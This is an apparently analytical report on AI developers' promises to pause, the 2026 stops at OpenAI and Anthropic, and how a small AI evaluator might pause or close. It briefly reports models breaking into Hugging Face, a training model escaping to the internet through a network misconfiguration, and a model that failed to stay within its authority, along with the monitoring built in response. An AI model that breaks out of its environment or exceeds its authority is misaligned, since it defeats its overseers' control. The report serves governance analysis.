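OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to stop work in certain circumstances, but they made these promises when stopping would have done them little harm. By 2026, either company could lose customers, staff and its place in a close race if it stopped. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI left its written promises in place and stopped or delayed work several times that year, but only one of those stops followed from a rule it had written beforehand.

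### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety. It therefore commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

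The Charter does not say who judges whether a rival is safety-conscious or who estimates its chances, so OpenAI decides both. The Charter has no waiver procedure, but OpenAI hardly needs one because it can decide that the condition has not been met. If a rival put its own chance of success within two years at 60%, OpenAI could answer that the chance is really 40%, that OpenAI itself is closer, or that the rival is careless, and it might honestly believe any of these. An outsider would need to see both companies' unreleased models and private forecasts to check, so no outsider can tell whether the condition has been met or whether OpenAI has ever considered the question.

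The promise's status is also unclear. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented it as part of a structure that gave the company good incentives. That structure also included a cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI has since removed. When OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, Euronews (2026) read them as dropping the promise. But the Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and the company's agreement with California obliges it to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to the promise and to describe how it has prepared. Until OpenAI answers, the promise stands, but outsiders have no reason to rely on it.

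### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how dangerous they could be, and higher levels required stronger safeguards. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic tested the models itself and interpreted the results. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the policy allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly.

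Anthropic has never announced a pause under this rule, but it had begun to revise the policy before the rule was seriously tested. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy then in force had broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024, which had changed the promise seven months before it fell due. Anthropic had disclosed the change where few people would look, in a marked-up document linked from its list of versions. The list itself did not highlight the change.

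Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic would now hold back development for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy instead requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out safety goals, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Anthropic can meet these requirements by publishing documents, without pausing development.

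Anthropic argues that a careful company cannot stop the race by leaving it. Less careful rivals would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the revenue and advanced models it needs for safety research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in November 2026. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz found the same position in the share prospectus, where Anthropic treats slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together.

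Lifland agrees that one country's slowdown would be too short, because he thinks safety needs many more years than America's lead over China provides. But he would still start by pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer of an international slowdown is serious. He would then negotiate that slowdown, and resume research only if the negotiations failed, as slowly as the race allowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic's case for carrying on depends on its work reducing the danger by more than its participation in the race increases it.

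Anthropic had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so the argument against stopping alone already applied. It can fairly answer that it hoped other developers and governments would adopt similar rules. Several developers did publish their own policies, but governments mostly did not make pauses compulsory. Even so, Anthropic should have stated that its promise depended on this hope.

### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

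OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a more exact trigger. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not contain that standard, but OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

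A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, which can include accepting any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. The framework has no formal waiver, but the chief executive's power to accept risk is close to one.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused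 the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the rest.

OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, which began two days later.

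OpenAI never stopped development completely, although a reader would expect that from the words "halt further development". OpenAI can reply that the halt lasts only until it has specified suitable safeguards, and that it had specified them by the time it designated the model Critical. On that reading, it may have complied with the rule as written. But OpenAI decided both when to call the model Critical and when to call the safeguards sufficient, so it could always announce the two together and never have to halt. It did slow some work more than three weeks before the designation, based only on a suspicion.

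*Not For Private Gain* objects that OpenAI improvised safeguards when it needed them, although its Preparedness Framework was supposed to set the standard first. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the framework generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and it faces penalties in California if it breaks that framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework leaves out OpenAI's duty to stop development at the Critical level. OpenAI could therefore ignore that duty without breaching the policy that California enforces.

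### The other stops of 2026

OpenAI's clearest stops followed incidents. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting that work resume, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

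On 20 September a model in training exploited a network configuration error and reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. The company has since built a control that can halt a research workload within 35 seconds of an order.

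Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. No published threshold required the delay, so it rested on OpenAI's judgement of one model's test results. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time.

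No incident prompted Anthropic to delay its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and make its behaviour more reliable. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

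| What stopped | Reason | How long | Cost the company gave | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some OpenAI work on Astra | Written rule on Critical models | From 7 August, in part | "Great cost and delays" to research, with the next two rows | Each workload meets new security requirements |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | As above | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
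| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The attack and the warning about Astra | Until 28 August | As above | New security requirements and more evidence of good behaviour |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | Escape on 20 September | 11 days | "A real competitive cost" | OpenAI completes further safety work |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | Open-ended | None given | The model meets OpenAI's safety standards |
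| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Company's choice | At least six weeks | Part of a lead of a few months | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

Neither company gave a dollar figure for its losses. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is a lasting expense. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. But both companies kept selling their existing models, and Anthropic released two new ones on 9 November. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

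No outsider has publicly confirmed when any of these stops began, how much work they covered or when they ended. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate Astra before release, but those evaluations would test the model rather than verify that work had stopped. The best outside evidence for Anthropic's delay is its share prospectus, which mentioned a postponement of more than a month in October. As techtrenches.dev points out, a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But only Anthropic knows the original start date and can decide when its security is good enough.

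The September stop was broader than the one under the written rule, and it had a definite beginning and end. A likely reason is that nobody inside OpenAI could deny that a model had reached the internet, whereas people can argue for weeks about whether a model is Critical. But if a company waits for an incident before it stops, the damage may already be done, as it was at Hugging Face.

### Promises that depend on rivals

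In November 2026 OpenAI began asking for limits that would bind all developers. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing them partly on perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for models that could solve long-standing mathematical problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If these are natural logarithms, the probability the models typically gave to the correct next piece rose from roughly 37% to 47%.

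OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that limits should govern how far AI may surpass people, and that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This statement is not yet a stopping condition, because it sets no numerical limit, names no judge and requires no particular response. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed tying limits to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But developers divide text differently and train on different data, so one company's perplexity may not be comparable with another's. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal also leaves open who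 would verify that a developer had earned the right to continue.

Companies have a good reason to make their promises to stop conditional. Two companies may both prefer a joint pause to a race, yet each may fear pausing alone. If each promises to stop when the other does, neither has to risk pausing alone, and outsiders may find the promise easier to believe because the companies sacrifice less by making it. But this works only if each company can see whether the other has stopped. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and its rivals can't verify whether it has paused either.

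A condition that requires everyone to agree also gives the least willing company a veto. Suppose that each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of joining a pause. The chance that all four join is:

0.8⁴ = 41%

techtrenches.dev called an earlier Anthropic pledge of this type one "that never has to be kept".

The wording of a promise can make it harder to escape. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. But OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more careful than the rival. The original safeguards apply until OpenAI has met all these requirements. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, development continues unless Anthropic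 has a significant lead, so uncertainty about the lead favours continuing.

Promises that depend on what rivals do are mostly easier to escape, as these companies have written them. They would be more credible if an outsider judged whether the condition was met and the company had to stop while that was unclear. Amodei's proposed law would partly do this, because regulators could block any developer's training or release, though a government might use that power as sparingly as developers have used their own power to stop.

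### What a small nonprofit can learn from this

The example evaluator isn't competing to build a model, so it cannot use a rival's progress as an excuse. Anthropic's retreat is therefore weak evidence that a nonprofit would abandon its own stopping conditions. OpenAI's pauses do not show that a nonprofit could afford to keep them, because OpenAI kept earning money from its existing models while it stopped training new ones. The evaluator is paid for the work it would have to stop. If it kept paying its staff, 11 days without work would cost about $271,000, or 9% of its $3 million reserve.

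The evidence is also limited to two companies, mostly during a single year, and comes largely from their own announcements. A company that considers pausing and decides against it normally announces nothing, so the public record may make developers look more willing to stop than they are.

Some lessons apply to the evaluator even if it faces different pressures, because they concern how rules work. OpenAI did not define its Critical standard in advance and had to do so while a valuable model was waiting. Before adopting a trigger for stopping work, the evaluator should decide what would allow work to restart.

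OpenAI's new monitoring is a better example. When the system reports a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if the breach is unconfirmed. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring, the first alert came more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although a system built after the incident should be expected to catch it.

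The evaluator could also make its pauses easier to verify than either company's. On the day a pause begins, it could send the guardian member a list of which projects have stopped, which continue and the conditions for restarting. The guardian could compare the list with timesheets and interview a few staff, then publish the pause's dates once work resumes. This would take perhaps two days of the guardian's time, and funders would not have to rely on the evaluator's word.

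## Closing an organisation and passing on its work

A board can reverse a pause because the organisation still has its staff, money and tests. When the organisation closes, all of these go elsewhere, and a board that waits until it has to close the organisation may have little time to decide who should receive what.

### Four endings

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that helped start the academic study of risks from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with funding for three years, and it grew to about 40 staff. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. FHI had won a £13.3 million grant two years earlier, but much of the money went unspent because it couldn't hire. Its lead researchers gradually left. In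 late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg worked at FHI and warns that his history is not unbiased. The faculty might give a different account. He mainly blames the faculty's bureaucracy. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. But he also thinks FHI neglected university politics and misjudged how its messages would sound to the rest of the university. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and is now the Centre for the Governance of AI.

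The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, ended research programmes without closing. In 2017 it began a project to find a new foundation for AI systems that people could reliably control. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Soares had been one of the project's main supporters, so this is an example of leaders stopping their own work without a formal trigger.

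MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. In June 2024 it parted with its Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of how agents reason and make decisions. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding. One of the researchers reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that these discussions took up much of the first half of the year. More than a month after leaving, the researcher had neither a job nor a grant. MIRI was not short of money. It expected to spend $5.6 million that year and had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019.

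Effective Ventures had much less warning. It was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed projects of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. When the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, the British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. One of its trustees ran FTX's foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to its grant fund. The other trustees excluded both from decisions about the bankruptcy, set the money aside and reported the matter to the regulator within eight days.

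The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly". It also found that the charity had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and that it had not followed its own financial procedures as its income grew. The British charity returned about $4.2 million. Together the two charities paid back $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to ChainCatcher's *A charity has agreed to repay approximately $26.8 million in donations*.

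After settling with FTX's estate, Effective Ventures announced in its *EV updates* that its projects would become separate organisations. These included 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Effective Ventures' British charity expected at the time to wind down "in 2025 or beyond", according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures to shut down in the UK*.

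Atlantic Philanthropies closed because its founder, Chuck Feeney, believed in giving money away while he was alive. In 2002 he and the board decided to commit the whole endowment, nearly $4 billion, by 2016 and to close by 2020. *Operating for Limited Life* (Lurie, 2020) describes how staff reviewed each programme to see which they could end quickly and which needed a slower exit. Atlantic also made large final grants to organisations that could carry on the work. It closed on schedule, after making $8 billion in grants over 38 years (*From $8 Billion to Zero*, Carleton University, 2021).

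| | Cause | Warning | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Its host froze hiring and fundraising | About four years from the freeze, but only months from the final decision | A team that had already left, its publications and its former staff's new projects |
| MIRI's research programmes | Leaders lost hope in them | Published doubts a year before the first ended; months of talks before the second | MIRI itself and its published research |
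| Effective Ventures | A funder's collapse exposed the danger of keeping many projects in one body | None of the collapse; about a year before it announced the separation | The projects, as separate organisations |
| Atlantic Philanthropies | The founder's choice | 18 years | Its grantees, a fellowship network and an archive at Cornell University |

Warning helps only if the organisation has the authority and money to act on it. FHI had more warning than Effective Ventures but was part of a university, so it could not simply take its grant and staff elsewhere. The Atlantic Philanthropies had the authority and the money, but according to its own *2020 Hindsights*, it did not adopt guiding principles for its final years until 2011. Its closure was also the easiest of the four, because a foundation that gives away its own money does not need to persuade anyone to fund its last year.

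### Whether to close, merge, split or change purpose

Suppose the example evaluator's obsolescence condition applies because a larger nonprofit does most of the same tests equally well for half the price. If the evaluator's staff are still useful, a merger would keep them together in a secure organisation. But the partner's purpose clause would then govern their work, so the ban on training frontier models would no longer apply to them unless the partner had one too. The partner would also inherit the evaluator's debts and contracts, which may deter it from merging.

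Splitting makes more sense when only some programmes are failing, or when one project's legal trouble could drain money from the others. But small organisations are expensive to run. If the evaluator split into two bodies of 15 people and each had to add an accountant and an operations manager, the four extra posts would cost $1.2 million a year. Outside help can reduce the burden at the start. A commenter in a forum discussion titled *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* credited Effective Ventures' staff with helping Giving What We Can set up sound governance from its first day.

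A new purpose can be right for an organisation if people starting from nothing would choose its team to pursue it. Sceptics asked whether that was true of the March of Dimes. MIRI has changed course more than once. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, but by about 2003 it was working on the dangers of such AI instead. That change looks wise now, and closing MIRI in 2003 would have been a loss. The change of 2023 is harder to judge. One of MIRI's staff publicly disagreed with it, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength. A new purpose can also keep an organisation going without keeping its team. MIRI was still running in June 2026, when MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily commentary on AI news, but the Agent Foundations researchers had gone.

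Much of what a team knows is not in its files. Sandberg quotes a colleague who thought that FHI had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator who copied its structure would achieve nothing. Secrecy makes a team's knowledge even harder to pass on. MIRI kept most of its 2017 programme private, so outsiders could not easily take up what it had learned. The example evaluator should therefore try to move whole teams to another organisation, with a grant to pay them, before it sends anyone its documents.

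Closure remains the best choice when nobody wants the team as a unit, or when the work itself does harm. It also frees money and people for something better. Sandberg regrets FHI's end but recognises that an organisation can outlive its mission and keep using resources that others need.

### The six months of an orderly closure

The example evaluator spends $750,000 a month. The plan below lets it finish urgent work and then shrink.

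| Month | Share of normal spending | Cost | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $750,000 | Vote, tell everyone affected, stop accepting new work |
| 2 | 100% | $750,000 | Finish or hand over evaluations, list debts and grants, choose a successor |
| 3 | 75% | $562,500 | Move teams and tests to the successor |
| 4 | 50% | $375,000 | Return or destroy confidential data, end the lease |
| 5 | 25% | $187,500 | Pay debts, settle unspent grants |
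| 6 | 25% | $187,500 | Transfer remaining assets, finish the accounts, publish the final report |

The board should vote on both the closure and a written plan for it. Under Delaware law, any member entitled to elect directors can vote on dissolution, so the guardian member should vote too. The chair should tell the staff, funders and developers on the same day, and notify the attorney general of each state where the evaluator is registered as a charity. An English charity would deal with the Charity Commission instead, and ask to be removed from its register at the end.

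A closing organisation should pay its debts before it gives money to a successor. A Delaware corporation continues to exist for three years after dissolution so that it can pay claims and defend lawsuits, and the board should keep some money in reserve for late claims. Effective Ventures was right to settle with FTX's estate before it began to separate its projects, because a claimant might otherwise have pursued money that had already been transferred. A charity may also have to return past donations if a funder goes bankrupt. American law lets a bankruptcy trustee reclaim some payments made in the previous two years, and the evaluator's main foundation gives it $8 million over two years.

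The evaluator must not use a grant restricted to one project to pay for another. For each restricted grant, the operations manager should ask the funder in writing whether to return the unspent part or pass it to the successor. The dissolution clause determines where the remaining assets go. The guardian should check that the successor has a matching purpose, can store the tests safely and has the money to use them. A written agreement should bind the successor to keep using the tests for that purpose.

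Federal law requires only employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, so it doesn't protect the evaluator's 30 staff. Their contracts should promise at least 60 days' notice. The evaluator also needs a few people to stay to the end, including whoever understands the accounts and computer systems, and should offer them a bonus for staying. It must then send the IRS a final tax return that lists who received its assets.

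The final report should explain why the evaluator closed, where the money went, who now holds the tests and what went wrong. MIRI's account of its 2017 programme is a good model because MIRI admits failure in it and leaves the cause open. When MIRI later announced the end of its Agent Foundations team, a reader responded by asking for a similar post-mortem. The report should also remain available after the evaluator is gone. FHI lost the ability to update its university website in 2022, two years before it closed. The evaluator should place its public reports in a university archive and keep its web address for ten years, so that nobody can buy it and publish false results under the old name.

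### Confidential data, dangerous tests and unfinished evaluations

An AI evaluator also holds material that could cause harm in the wrong hands, and much of it belongs to other people. Its contracts with developers will probably forbid it to pass their confidential data to a successor. It should ask each developer whether to transfer, return or destroy the data, and get a signed record of what was done. A developer might use this step to get rid of the evidence behind a critical report. The evaluator should therefore negotiate a term in its original contracts that lets an independent custodian, such as a law firm, keep that evidence for a few years in case somebody disputes the report.

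When an evaluator closes, another organisation needs to take responsibility for the vulnerabilities it has not yet published. Suppose the evaluator has told a developer how to defeat a model's safeguards, and the developer has used 40 of the 90 days it was given to fix the flaw. If nobody could publish the flaw at the deadline, the developer would lose its main reason to hurry. The successor, or a government institute, should receive the list of open flaws with their original deadlines, and the right to publish each flaw when its deadline passes.

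An evaluator's most dangerous test materials may include working attack software, questions about making biological weapons, and models it has adapted to ignore their safeguards. These should go only to a body that has security at least as good and a real need for them. If no such body exists, two employees should destroy every copy, including backups, and sign a record that describes the material without reproducing it. Destruction wastes years of work that somebody may later have to repeat, but an unguarded archive would be worse. The board should make this decision while the organisation still employs the people who know where the copies are.

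A successor does not automatically inherit the evaluator's access to unreleased models, because each developer grants access to a particular organisation under a contract. The successor has to negotiate its own access, which could take longer than six months, so it should begin as soon as the board chooses it. The evaluator should cancel its accounts on the day its testers leave.

If a test is unfinished, the evaluator should complete it, hand it over along with the people running it, or announce that it has stopped. The evaluator should not issue a hurried approval. Finished reports can also mislead, because a developer may keep citing a favourable one long after changing its model. Each report should carry a notice stating which version was tested and that nobody is updating the result.

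### The closure reserve

The six months in the plan add up as follows:

$750,000 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) = $2,812,500

This leaves out severance. If the average salary is $180,000, two months' pay for 30 people costs $900,000. Another $150,000 might cover lawyers, the final audit, bonuses for the last few staff and secure destruction of data. The full closure reserve is then about $3.86 million, or 43% of a year's budget. Some income might continue for a month or two, but the board can't count on it.

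The evaluator's $3 million reserve would pay for the six months and leave $187,500, or $6,250 for each employee. The reserve is also supposed to cover ordinary emergencies. If the foundation withdrew and the board cut nothing, the reserve would last nine months. After 17 days, however, it would be too small to pay for an orderly closure, even without severance.

The board must therefore set the closure money aside before any stopping condition applies. Once one does, funders may withhold their next payments, developers may cancel contracts, and directors will be tempted to spend whatever is left on trying to save the organisation. Kids Company had almost nothing in the bank when its donors withdrew, and it closed within days. A board that knows it cannot afford to close properly also has a reason to deny that a stopping condition applies.

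The evaluator should hold the closure reserve in a separate account that needs the guardian's signature for withdrawals, because if the reserve were only labelled in the accounts, the board could remove the label by an ordinary vote. Its grant agreements should restrict this money to closure or handover. Creditors could still claim the money if the evaluator became insolvent, which is another reason to start closing while it can pay everyone. Once fully in force, the cap on any one funder's share of spending would add $1.5 million a year to reserves, enough to fill the $862,500 gap in about seven months.

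Funders may reasonably object that nearly $4 million could pay for 13 people's work for a year instead of sitting in a bank. A three-month closure, with spending at 100% of normal in the first month, 50% in the second and 25% in the third, would cost only $1.3 million before severance. A reserve of that size might suit an institute whose work is already public. An evaluator with dangerous materials and unfinished tests should keep the larger sum, and any money left over can go to its successor.
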